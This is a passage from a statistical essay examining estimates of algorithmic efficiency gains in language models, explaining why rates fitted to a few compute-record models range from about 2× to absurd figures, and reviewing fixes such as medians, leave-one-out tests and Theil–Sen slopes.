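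This estimate comes from only one pair of models, which Scher chose partly because both were near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out. The calculation also treats the two models as equally capable, but the newer one scored higher, so the compute saving at equal capability was larger than 11×. Scher doesn't estimate how much larger.

Part of the newer model's lead comes from its training to reason at length before answering. Scher therefore also compared the base models, the versions before post-training, and found them very close in capability. If that is right, Alibaba cut the compute needed to train an equally good base model about elevenfold in seven and a half months, and the reasoning training improved the newer model further.

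### The step from reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, August 2025) estimates how much reasoning added more generally in the first reasoning models. Ho later listed it among the "lines on a graph" estimates, although its line runs through models of different sizes rather than successive records.

The calculation fits an S-shaped curve that links pre-training compute to benchmark score for a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. The curve then shows how much compute an ordinary model in the family would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. Dividing that by the compute of the reasoning model's non-reasoning counterpart gives the "compute-equivalent gain".

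Compared with GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 showed a gain of about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Ho and Berg think the reasoning training itself added less than 20% to the compute. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found gains between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. That comparison assumes that the newer Claude is essentially the older one with reasoning training, which Anthropic has only hinted at.

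The gains also depend on how long the models are allowed to think. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates two to three times as much text as its predecessor with "extended thinking" switched off, and switching it on multiplies that amount by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the improvement, on a logarithmic scale, to the training and half to the longer thinking. The longer thinking saves training compute but uses more compute each time someone runs the model.

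The benefit also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were largest in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer. However, in their curve they attribute all of the improvement within the GPT series to compute. If better algorithms and data also contributed, compute alone would have raised scores more slowly, and the true gain from reasoning would be larger than 10×.

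A gain of this kind happens once, but it can steepen a line that runs from ordinary models to reasoning models. A tenfold gain spread over two years adds about 0.5 OOMs per year. Scher's lines for 15 and 20 have slopes of about 1.0, so the gain from reasoning could account for roughly half of each. It can't explain a steep line that includes only reasoning models.

For the Epoch AI essay, Ho applied similar reasoning to two models released much further apart. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho used the non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how much compute that improvement was worth, and the estimate works out to 2× to 5× a year. This rate is lower than most of those from the lines, and it covers a period more than twice as long as any of those rates does.

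### Estimates from 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a much larger dataset of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the paper is a statistical analysis, but one part tracks the least training compute needed to reach a fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The threshold is 15% after correcting for random guessing, low enough that a model had passed it by January 2023.

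Among ten major developers, the compute needed to pass fell by a factor of 50, from 10²³·¹ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The two models scored similarly, at 16.6% and 18.0%. None of the reduction comes from reasoning training, because the dataset leaves out reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues attribute the reduction in roughly equal parts to techniques that spread across the industry and to advantages of particular developers.

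When they included small developers, the factor rose from 50 to nearly 8,000. They don't give annual rates, but the reductions could cover at most the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025. Over 26 months, a factor of 50 is about 6× a year and a factor of 8,000 is about 63×. Both rates would be higher if the reductions ended before March 2025. The same threshold and benchmark can therefore produce a rate near the bottom or the top of the published range, depending on whose models are in the dataset. A larger dataset doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the line is drawn through record holders and so depends on the most extreme models in the dataset.

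Very small language models can still be retrained. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay written after Ho's, uses a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Since 2024, contestants have competed to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each entry has to use the same dataset and reach the same "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Every record also has a documented run, which makes the contest the closest equivalent for language models to the AlexNet comparison.

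The essay estimates that the compute needed fell about 30× between 2019 and 2026, or 1.6× a year, which is almost the same rate as for AlexNet. Including better training data raises the total to around 300×, or 2.2× a year, though the data estimate relies on incomplete information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2. The author also estimated the operation counts, with help from AI models. Some of the winning tricks probably don't work on larger models, so the contest results may overstate progress. But the contest may also miss improvements that only help at a larger scale, and it doesn't cover post-training.

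Andrej Karpathy, whose code the contest grew out of, made a similar comparison in money. According to Karpathy, as quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the largest GPT-2 in 2019, and by January 2026 he could beat its average score on 22 tests for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the drop. The speedrun essay estimates that the price of a given amount of computation fell roughly tenfold from 2019 to 2024. Dividing by ten leaves a factor of about 60, or 1.8× a year, for better algorithms, better data and fuller use of the chips.

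## Why do so few points give such noisy, sometimes absurd rates?

The rates for language models range from 1.6× a year in the NanoGPT contest to 30,000× a year at one of Scher's thresholds. Part of that gap exists because the two rates measure different things, but much of it comes from fitting lines to a few points close together in time.

### Why points are scarce

Release dates are easy to find, but training compute often isn't. Epoch AI's database has a compute figure for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%). Outsiders calculate compute from parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times, but according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing these for several of their largest models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which describes an index scoring 13 companies on disclosure, lists training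 compute as one of four topics on which the whole industry is opaque.

The gaps in compute data are worst among the most capable models. Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Only nine of them have an estimate it calls high-precision, and eight have no figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For several others, Epoch AI inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

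A missing model can also put the wrong model at the start of a line. Scher's line for a score of 45 begins with xAI's Grok 3 because OpenAI's o1, which reached that level earlier, has no compute estimate. o1 plausibly used less compute, in which case Grok 3 was never an efficiency record.

Benchmarks also limit the number of data points. Most saturate within a year or two, and few people go back to run old models on new tests. Other models have also had little time to match the highest scores. The first model in Scher's dataset to score 65 came out on 29 September 2025, and the data end on 17 December.

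Finally, the method discards most of the models that remain. Fifteen models in Scher's dataset score at least 45, but only six of them used less compute than every earlier one, and the other nine have no effect on the line. At a score of 10, three models out of 67 set the line. Collecting more models helps surprisingly little. Suppose that compute followed no trend and the models came out in random order. The second model would then have a one in two chance of being a record, the third a one in three chance, and so on, so the expected number of records among n models is

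1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

With no trend, a dataset of 15 models would contain 3.3 record lows on average, and one of 80 would contain 5.0. Doubling the dataset adds only about 0.7 of a record. A falling trend produces more records, but their number still grows much more slowly than the dataset.

### Why the time span matters more than the number of points

The standard error of a fitted slope, which is the typical size of its random error, is

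standard error = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here σ is the typical vertical distance of the points from the true line, in OOMs, and t̄ is the average date. The sum under the root measures how widely the dates spread. For six evenly spaced points over a span of T years, the sum is 0.7 × T², so doubling the span halves the error.

The following example is an illustration and comes from none of the studies. It takes σ as 0.3 OOMs, a factor of two. That is about the error in compute alone when every estimate has Epoch AI's best grade, "confident". Dividing that grade's 90% interval, about 0.5 OOMs either way, by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of 0.3. With six points over seven years, as on the AlexNet line,

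standard error = 0.3 / √(0.7 × 7²) = 0.051 OOMs per year

The 95% interval is ±2.78 standard errors, which is ±0.14 OOMs per year, or a factor of 1.4 either way. If the same six points cover seven months, the interval is twelve times wider, at ±1.7 OOMs per year, or a factor of about 50 either way. A true rate of 10× a year could then easily be estimated as 1× or 100×.

| Points | Time span | Standard error (OOMs per year) | 95% interval (OOMs per year) | As a factor either way |
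|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 years | 0.05 | ±0.14 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2 years | 0.18 | ±0.50 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 14 months | 0.31 | ±0.85 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 months | 0.47 | ±1.05 | 11 |
| 6 | 7 months | 0.61 | ±1.71 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 years | 0.21 | ±2.7 | 500 |
| 3 | 7 months | 0.73 | ±9.2 | 1.7 billion |

Twelve points over seven months give a wider confidence interval for the rate than six points over fourteen months. To match the precision of six points over seven years, an analyst with only seven months of data would need about 600 records, far more than any dataset of language models contains.

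The rows with three points are so much worse because the interval has to allow for not knowing σ, the scatter around the line. An analyst usually has to estimate the scatter from the same points as the line. Fitting the line's slope and height uses up two pieces of information, so six points leave four for estimating the scatter (statisticians call these degrees of freedom), and three points leave only one. With only one, the estimated scatter can be tiny by luck, because three unrelated points can happen to fall close to a line. To allow for this, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 2.78 for six points to 3.2 for five, 4.3 for four and 12.7 for three.

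A straight line passes exactly through any two points, however wrong they are, so two points alone provide no measure of error. Three of Scher's main lines are fitted to only two points, which is a good reason to give them no weight.

### How a short gap becomes an enormous yearly rate

Turning a saving into an annual rate means raising it to a power:

annual reduction factor = (compute saving)^(12 / months between releases)

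Over a gap of more than a year this shrinks the number, and over a shorter gap it inflates it. The same fivefold saving can therefore give almost any rate:

| Time between the two models | Calculation | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5^0.5 | 2.2× |
| 1 year | 5^1 | 5× |
| 6 months | 5^2 | 25× |
| 3 months | 5^4 | 625× |
| 1 month | 5^12 | 244 million× |
| 1 week | 5^52 | about 2 × 10³⁶× |

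The row for one month describes a real pair of models, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released about a month later. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used around five times less training compute. Ho and colleagues mention the pair in a footnote as a warning and don't include the implied annual rate of 5^12 among their results. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho repeats the example and doubts that it reflects genuine progress.

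Small changes in the inputs move this rate a long way. The actual gap was 29 days, from 9 July to 7 August 2025, and using it in place of a twelfth of a year raises the rate from 244 million to about 630 million. The compute figures matter even more. If both had the "confident" grade, the standard error of the slope would be

0.3 × √2 / (1/12) ≈ 5.1 OOMs per year

The slope is 8.4 OOMs per year, so a 95% interval of ±10 would include zero. We therefore can't tell from this pair of models whether there was any progress in that month.

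The companies' choices explain the saving better than a month of new ideas does. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model because it was short of time and hadn't yet worked out how to apply the new techniques at the scale of GPT-4.5. Those techniques dated from around September 2024, almost a year before GPT-5. xAI, meanwhile, spent about $500 million training Grok 4. The two companies had followed different strategies in parallel and happened to release their models close together.

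Scher points to a similar pair. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3, and both scored at least 45. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude, a 13.5-fold difference. Annualised, that is a factor of about 10⁵⁹, but Scher comments that nobody found an order of magnitude of algorithmic improvements in that week. Epoch AI bases its Claude estimate, and a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on Anthropic's comments that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The two ends of that range would give annual factors of about 10⁸⁵ and 10³⁵.

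A short gap between two records distorts the slope less when it falls within a longer line, because least squares fits one slope to all the records rather than annualising each step separately. Two records a week apart act almost like two measurements at the same date, and the line passes somewhere between them. The distortion is greatest when the line has few other records.

### The most extreme lines

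Scher ran the analysis three times. The main version uses compute estimates that Epoch AI grades "confident" or "likely", another uses only "confident" estimates, and the third uses every available estimate. The table shows the most extreme lines from all three, with some ordinary ones for comparison. The column for the fall along the line, an extra calculation, shows how far the fitted line drops between its first and last points.

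| Threshold | Compute estimates admitted | Records | Days covered | Fall along the line | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Confident | 2 | 280 | 1.12× | 1.15× |
| 10 | Confident and likely | 3 | 405 | 110× | 70× |
| 45 | Confident and likely | 6 | 205 | 330× | 30,000× |
| 50 | Confident and likely | 2 | 36 | 1.08× | 2.1× |
| 50 | All | 3 | 63 | 680× | 2.65 × 10¹⁶× |
| 55 | All | 3 | 75 | 83× | 2.2 billion× |
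| 60 | All | 3 | 82 | 68× | 145 million× |
| 65 | All | 3 | 82 | 120× | 2.1 billion× |

The falls along the lines are all between 1.08× and 680×, which is still a wide range but not an absurd one. The absurd numbers appear only in the last column, where falls over a few weeks or months are extrapolated at the same pace to a whole year.

The line for 45 is the least extreme of the steep ones and the hardest to dismiss. It has six records over nearly seven months. If the scatter were 0.3 OOMs and the records were evenly spaced, its slope of 4.5 OOMs per year would have an interval of about ±1.8, or from roughly 500× to 1.8 million× a year. So ordinary errors in compute can't explain the whole slope. A misleading first point is a more likely reason, since the line starts with Grok 3 and probably should have started with o1.

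At a score of 50, adding one model to the dataset changes the rate from 2.1× to 26.5 quadrillion× a year. The main analysis has two records there, from 5 August and 10 September 2025, and the second used only about 7% less compute than the first. Including models with weaker estimates adds Grok 4, released on 9 July. The resulting slope implies that Grok 4 used around 900 times as much compute as the record that followed it 27 days later. Even with ordinary scatter of 0.3 OOMs, three points at these dates would give an interval of about ±31 OOMs per year, almost twice the size of the slope.

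The slowest line is no more informative. At a score of 10, only two of the 49 models with "confident" compute estimates set records. The second came nine months after the first and used about 10% less compute, which gives a rate of 1.15× a year. If each estimate were off by a factor of two, the rate could be as high as 7× a year, or models could have become less efficient. The main analysis adds GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and used far more training compute, and this raises the rate at the same threshold to 70× a year.

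### Where the scatter comes from

The examples so far assumed that scatter came only from errors in compute and that every estimate was "confident". A "likely" estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.6 OOMs, twice that of a "confident" one. If every point were "likely", the interval for six points over seven months would double to ±3.4 OOMs per year, a factor of about 2,600. The uncertainty often comes from a single missing detail. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported training it on one chip for one week but didn't report the number format, which leaves its compute uncertain by a factor of four.

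Errors in the capability scores add more noise. In Epoch AI's capabilities data, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 139.6, with a range from 134.5 to 142.7. On the older scale that Ho and colleagues used, that range would be very roughly 0.3 units wide, which is the width of a whole bucket. So chance can determine whether a model falls in one bucket or the next.

The buckets also create scatter when the scores are exactly right. By the average return on computation that Ho and colleagues found, 0.3 units of capability are worth

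e^(0.3 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times as much compute

Two models made with the same recipe, one at the bottom of a bucket and one at the top, would therefore differ sixfold in training compute without any algorithmic progress. If models are spread evenly across the bucket, this adds about 0.22 OOMs of scatter, not much less than the scatter from a "confident" compute estimate.

A threshold creates a different problem because a small difference in score can decide whether a model counts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis rounds this to 50 on its website, but Scher used the unrounded score, so the model missed the 50-point threshold. If it had counted in the version with all compute estimates, the line would have started in February 2025, and Grok 4 would not have been a record because it used more compute than Claude. A rough calculation using Epoch AI's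 estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 gives a rate of about 4,000× a year in that case, instead of 26.5 quadrillion×.

Some of the older scores are estimates. Artificial Analysis publishes provisional scores for models that it has not yet tested, and its data feed doesn't clearly mark them. These scores probably affect the early ends of the lines most. Scher repeated the analysis with models released since July 2024, most of which the company had tested itself, and the median slope stayed at 1.2 OOMs per year. Provisional scores therefore probably don't explain the typical rate, though they could still distort individual lines.

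Release dates also add noise, because models come out some time after their developers settle on the methods, and the delay varies. Training runs for leading models can last more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI, and companies then spend different amounts of time on testing before release. If the true trend is 1.2 OOMs per year, a three-month difference in delay moves a point by 0.3 OOMs relative to the line, as much as a typical "confident" compute error. On the AlexNet line, which falls by only 0.23 OOMs per year, the same difference would move a point about a fifth as far. Some dates in Epoch AI's database are also approximate. If only the month is known, the date is entered as the 15th, and if only the year is known, as 1 July. An error of two weeks could reverse the order of Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

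The last source of noise would remain even if every number were exact. Developers differ in skill, data and what they are trying to build, and successive records often come from different developers. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Parameter count isn't the same as compute, but a gap that large shows how much two recipes can differ at about the same time. The slope therefore depends on who releases first. If the less efficient developer reaches a level first, the line is steep. If the more efficient one does, the other model never sets a record and doesn't appear on the graph.

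Statistical models have a related problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study that Ho co-wrote, used an equation that assumed all developers had equally good software at any given time. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this false assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower. The lines method doesn't use this equation, but it treats the gap between two developers as a change over time.

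### Why a dozen lines are not a dozen measurements

Errors in the separate lines don't cancel out, even when there are ten or twelve of them, because the lines aren't independent. A model that scores 52 passes every threshold from 5 to 50 and can appear on all ten of those lines. If it uses less compute than every earlier model that scored at least 30, it also uses less than every earlier model that scored at least 35, 40, 45 or 50, since those models all belong to the first group. One capable model that uses very little compute therefore sets a record on several lines at once.

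The lines in Scher's main results share many of their end points. The first four all start with GPT-4, three lines end on 15 July 2025, and five end on 10 September 2025. The twelve lines have 24 end points, but these fall on only twelve different dates. End points influence a slope most because they are farthest from the average date. If the compute estimate for a model at the end of the 45-point line were too low by a factor of two, the slope would be too steep by about 0.4 OOMs per year, and the other lines that end with the same model would err in the same direction. The four rates above 100 million× in the table of extreme lines also share an end point, since all four lines start with Grok 4.

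Ho and colleagues used ten buckets that overlap instead of nesting. At most four of them can be chosen so that none overlap. There are several such sets of four, and their median rates range from 6.5× to 22.5× a year.

Scher's twelve slopes average 1.48 OOMs per year, with a standard deviation of 1.07. If the slopes were independent, the 95% interval for the average would be about ±0.68 OOMs, or 6× to 140× a year. If, because of overlap, they hold only as much information as four independent lines, the interval grows to about ±1.7 OOMs, or 0.6× to 1,500× a year. Nobody knows how many independent lines they are equivalent to, and both intervals assume that the slopes follow a bell curve, which the 45-point line makes doubtful.

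Some errors affect every line at once, so averaging doesn't remove them. If Epoch AI's compute estimates were consistently too low for newer models, all the lines would be too steep. The possibility of shared errors also makes the apparent agreement between Ho and colleagues' median of 10× a year and Scher's 16× weaker evidence. The two analyses measured capability in different ways, which gives some protection against a fault in one index, but both took their compute estimates from Epoch AI and cover many of the same models.

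## How are outliers handled, and does it work?

A model can distort a line for three reasons. Its compute estimate may be wrong. If it is the first model in the dataset to reach the level, it may have used far more compute than it needed, which makes the line start too high. If it came later, it may have used exceptionally little compute, which pulls the end of the line down.

Some outliers reflect real differences between models rather than wrong estimates, because developers train some models wastefully and others with exceptionally little compute. Grok 3, the first model on the 45-point line in Scher's analysis, was probably trained wastefully. EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, from the South Korean company LG, may be a later model trained with exceptionally little compute. It has only 1.2 billion parameters but is on the line for a score of 25, a level that GPT-4 didn't reach.

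An inefficient first model is a legitimate starting point for the line if the goal is to measure catch-up progress, as Scher does, but not if the goal is to measure how fast the best recipes are improving.

### Why efficiency records favour underestimated compute

The method keeps a model if its compute figure is lower than every earlier model's. A figure can be low because the developer used little compute or because an analyst underestimated it, and the method treats both cases the same way. Overestimating a later model's compute usually just keeps that model from becoming a record. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

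The size of the effect is easiest to see in an imaginary world without progress. The following calculation is an illustration and comes from none of the studies. Suppose that developers release 20 models, all equally capable and all trained with the same amount of compute. The estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOMs, about that of Epoch AI's "confident" grade. On average, the lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies 1.87 standard deviations below the mean:

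1.87 × 0.3 ≈ 0.56 OOMs, and 10^0.56 ≈ 3.6

The model with the lowest estimated compute appears to have used 3.6 times less than it did. The first model's error is zero on average, so the line falls by about 0.56 orders of magnitude even without any algorithmic progress.

| Equal models in the group | Apparent saving with errors of 0.3 OOMs ("confident") | Apparent saving with errors of 0.6 OOMs ("likely") |
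|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| 5 | 2.2× | 5.0× |
| 10 | 2.9× | 8.4× |
| 20 | 3.6× | 13× |
| 80 | 5.4× | 29× |

A false saving of 3.6× looks like progress of 1.9× a year if it is spread over two years, or 5.6× a year if it is spread over nine months. The fitted slope will usually be steeper still, because the line ends at the lowest figure, which is as likely to come early as late. Adding models makes this bias larger, whereas most noise shrinks as the dataset grows.

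Selection should affect real datasets less than the imaginary one. Models in real datasets differ greatly in how much compute they used, so only the few that used the least have a chance of setting a record, and when there is real progress the older models no longer do. Selection can't explain a line that falls by a factor of 330, as the one for 45 points does. But it could account for a noticeable part of the slope of the lines for 30, 35 and 40 points, which cover less than nine months and fall by factors of only about 6 to 8.

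### Correcting and filtering the compute estimates

Scher's early versions used Epoch AI's figures uncorrected and gave much higher rates, such as 200× a year. A couple of models were responsible, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B. Scher investigated the models that affected the lines most and corrected the figures that were clearly wrong. The published weighted mean is 57× a year, so a few database entries may have inflated the earlier result by a factor of about 3.5.

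Checking outliers is worth doing, but it catches only large errors. A model whose compute is underestimated by a factor of two looks just like a slightly better model. The check also covers only the models on the lines, so it can find compute figures that are too low but misses later models whose figures are too high, since those never appear on a line. It reduces the selection bias, but some real records may stay hidden.

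Filtering by Epoch AI's confidence grades is more systematic. Scher's weighted mean is 55× a year with all compute estimates, 57× with those graded "confident" or "likely", and 47× with "confident" ones only. The medians are 70×, 16× and 13×. The weighted mean looks impressively stable, but the separate lines behind it are not:

| Threshold | All estimates | Confident and likely | Confident only |
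|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17× | 16× | 3.2× |
| 10 | 70× | 70× | 1.15× |
| 15 | 11× | 11× | 33× |
| 20 | 8.6× | 8.6× | 40× |
| 25 | 120× | 210× | 270× |
| 30 | 17× | 17× | 10× |
| 35 | 34× | 26× | 19× |
| 40 | 16× | 16× | 16× |
| 45 | 30,000× | 30,000× | 19,000× |

The strictest filter removes GPT-4, which starts the first four lines in the other two versions. Without it, the lines for 5 and 10 start in July 2023 and are much flatter, while the lines for 15 and 20 don't start until the summer of 2024 and are much steeper. These changes largely cancel in the weighted mean, partly by luck.

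The filter also removes Grok 3, but the 45-point line stays almost as steep. This is weak evidence that the original slope was right, because the new line has only three records, all within 61 days, and falls by a factor of only about 5.

Filtering models by their grades is imprecise. Epoch AI gives each model a single grade for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain, so a filter can discard a model whose compute figure is reliable. A model gets the top grade most easily when its developer reports training details, so a strict filter also favours more open developers, whose rate of progress may differ from that of secretive ones.

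### Leaving out one model at a time

Scher's main test for outliers is a leave-one-out analysis. For each line, Scher removes each record in turn, works out again which models are records, and fits a new line. The records have to be worked out again because the removed one may have kept other models off the line. The table gives the lowest and highest resulting slopes, and its last column converts them to annual factors.

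| Threshold | Slope with all records (OOMs per year) | Lowest and highest slope with one record removed | As annual factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.96 to 1.35 | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | 1.85 | 0.06 to 7.01 | 1.15× to 10 million× |
| 15 | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 8× to 13× |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.52 | 8× to 33× |
| 25 | 2.32 | 1.70 to 2.50 | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | 1.22 | 1.13 to 1.41 | 14× to 26× |
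| 35 | 1.41 | 1.33 to 3.98 | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | 1.22 | 0.93 to 4.22 | 8.5× to 17,000× |
| 45 | 4.48 | 3.52 to 5.32 | 3,300× to 210,000× |

If the fast rates came from single models that used unusually large or small amounts of compute, removing those models should bring the slopes close to zero. This happens only on the 10-point line. On each of the other eight lines, the lowest rate is still about 8× a year or more. Scher concludes that outliers aren't the main reason for the rapid progress, and the table supports this for single outliers.

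The 10-point line has three records. Removing GPT-4 gives 1.15× a year, the same as the strictest filter. Removing the last record instead leaves two that are 125 days apart and differ about 250-fold, which gives ten million times a year. The published estimate, which uses all three records, is between these rates at 70× a year.

At 35 and 40 points, removing one record makes the line far steeper, probably because both lines start with a model from 20 January 2025. Without that model, they would start four weeks later with Grok 3, as the 45-point line does, and their slopes after the removal are close to that line's 4.48. If this is the reason, leaving out one efficient early model raises the 40-point estimate from 16× to 17,000× a year. OpenAI's o1, which has no compute estimate, may be the efficient early model missing from the 45-point line.

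The test only removes models, so it can't show how including o1 would change the estimate. It can also miss two outliers that distort the estimate in the same way, because one remains when the other is removed. And if selection has made most of the records appear to need too little compute, removing any one of them changes the estimate little.

### Weights, medians and discarded lines

Scher gives zero weight to the thresholds from 50 upwards, whose lines cover only a few weeks. Giving each of those lines a weight of 5, the lowest Scher uses elsewhere, would make a modest difference in the main version, reducing the weighted mean from 57× to about 37× because the lines happen to show slow progress. In the version with all compute estimates, the same change would raise the result from 55× to about 6,000×, because the rates at those thresholds reach 26.5 quadrillion× a year.

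The line for 45 points keeps a weight of 8 out of 68. Without it, the weighted mean falls from 57× a year to less than half of that:

(119.4 − 8 × 4.48) / (68 − 8) ≈ 1.39 OOMs per year, or 25×

Dropping the steepest line only moves the median of all the lines from 16.1× to 15.7×. But dropping only that line is a biased choice. A fairer version also drops the slowest line that has any weight, the one for 20 points, which gives 30×.

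In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho treats rates such as 30,000× as "obviously dubious outliers" and looks at the median of the lines, but adds that having to do this somewhat undermines trust in the method. Excluding the absurd rates is reasonable, but excluding them and then taking the median corrects for them twice. The median of Ho and colleagues' ten buckets is 10× a year, and it falls to 7.5× without the two buckets at 300× and 400×.

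A rule that discards absurd results also misses weak estimates that look plausible. It would remove a rate of 30,000× a year but keep a rate of 2× that is no better supported, even if it came from two models released five weeks apart. It is safer to decide which lines to include before seeing their slopes, for example by the number of records or the time they cover.

### The dispute over Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

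Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the paper by Ho and colleagues, objected to Scher's analysis in the comments. He argued that the fast rates came mainly from two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Both are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. He expected that without them the method would agree with earlier, slower estimates.

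Shah accepted that later models match Grok 3 with much less compute. But he thought catching up with Grok or Llama should be reported separately from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a single average describes neither. Separate findings would help readers who want to know how long a leading company's advantage lasts. They are hard to produce from public data, since the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini often don't disclose their compute.

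Scher answered with the leave-one-out results. Llama 3.1-405B sets a record only on the 25-point line, and it isn't the most influential model there. Without Grok 3, the 45-point line still has a slope of about 3.5 orders of magnitude per year. The lines for 30, 35 and 40 points include neither model and have rates of 16× to 26× a year. When Scher repeated the whole analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

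Shah conceded that the claim about the two models was wrong. He still considered the drop in the weighted mean large for the removal of two data points, and suspected that Grok 3 alone had caused it. The published numbers support him on this. Lowering the slope of the 45-point line from 4.48 to 3.52 reduces the weighted mean by

(4.48 − 3.52) × 8 / 68 ≈ 0.11 OOMs per year

and the whole drop was 0.12. Shah preferred the median for this reason.

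His other objection stood. Each record has to use less compute than the one before, so the method can't produce a rate below 1× a year. Within that limit, Scher's three versions gave rates from 1.15× to 26.5 quadrillion×, and the results changed greatly with choices that shouldn't matter much. Shah saw this, rather than the small dataset, as the main evidence that the method is unreliable.

Scher replied that the spread is a reason to doubt any particular number, which is why Scher's own estimate of 20× a year had such a wide interval. But most of the lines were still above the 3× a year Scher had previously believed. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. By the end, they disagreed more about how much to trust the method than about the rate.

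They also disagreed about the effect of leaving out proprietary models with no compute estimate. Scher thought it can make a line too steep, as the absence of o1 may have done at 45 points. Shah agreed that this can happen when a line starts with a model like Grok, but he expected missing models usually to make the measured rate too slow. He didn't explain why, but one possible reason is that some of the missing models are small, efficient ones from leading developers, which would have set later records and pulled the end of the line down.

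Either effect is possible, depending on which end of the line has the gap. Scher's explanation is more convincing at 45 points, where there is a specific candidate at the start of the line. For the other lines, nobody can tell which effect applies without the missing compute figures.

### What a median can and cannot repair

A median doesn't depend on how extreme a single line is, but several extreme lines with the same starting point can still move it. In the version with all compute estimates, the four lines that start with Grok 4 raise the median to 70×. The median of only the nine lines to which Scher gave any weight avoids this problem. It is 17× both with all estimates and in the main version, and 19× with "confident" estimates only.

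A median also can't remove an error that all the lines share. If the selection of records makes every slope too steep by 0.3 OOMs per year, the median slope is too steep by the same amount, and a true rate of 8× a year looks like 16×. So a stable median shows that no single steep line is responsible for the result, but the result could still be inaccurate.

### Sturdier ways to fit the lines

Least squares gives the most influence to the records at the ends of a line, which is also where wasteful first models and underpriced last ones appear. A common alternative is the Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between every pair of points.

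The six records at AlexNet's level form fifteen pairs, with slopes from 0.08 to 1.33 OOMs per year. The steepest slope comes from two networks released eleven weeks apart. The median slope, which is the Theil–Sen estimate, is 0.235, almost the same as the least-squares slope of 0.229. If AlexNet's compute had been overestimated tenfold, the least-squares rate would rise from 1.7× to 2.3× a year, while the Theil–Sen rate would rise only to 1.9×.

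A line needs at least five records for this protection to work against even one bad record. One bad record among six affects five of the fifteen pairs, but one among three affects two of the three. For Scher's 10-point line, the Theil–Sen slope is about 2.2 OOMs per year, or 160×, which is even higher than the least-squares 70×. Theil–Sen also doesn't correct for selection, because it uses the same records.

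Another option is to require a minimum time span. With a minimum of one year, four of Scher's lines remain, and their median is 13× a year. With two years, three remain, and the median is 11×. This removes the absurd rates and is justified because short lines are the least precise. But all the remaining lines start with GPT-4, so any error in its compute figure affects all of them, and they cover only low levels of capability.

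A third possibility is to keep every line but fit them all with one common slope. Each threshold gets its own starting height, and all the lines fall at the same rate. The common slope is then a weighted average of the separate slopes, in which line j has the weight

wⱼ = Σ(t − t̄ⱼ)²

where t is the date of each record on that line and t̄ⱼ is their average. A line that covers ten times as long a period gets about a hundred times the weight, so nobody has to choose weights by judgement. The last row below is a rough calculation of this slope from Scher's published results. It assumes evenly spaced records, because the results give only the first and last dates.

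| Way of combining the lines | All estimates | Confident and likely | Confident only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the slopes | 34,000× | 30× | 20× |
| Scher's weighted mean | 55× | 57× | 47× |
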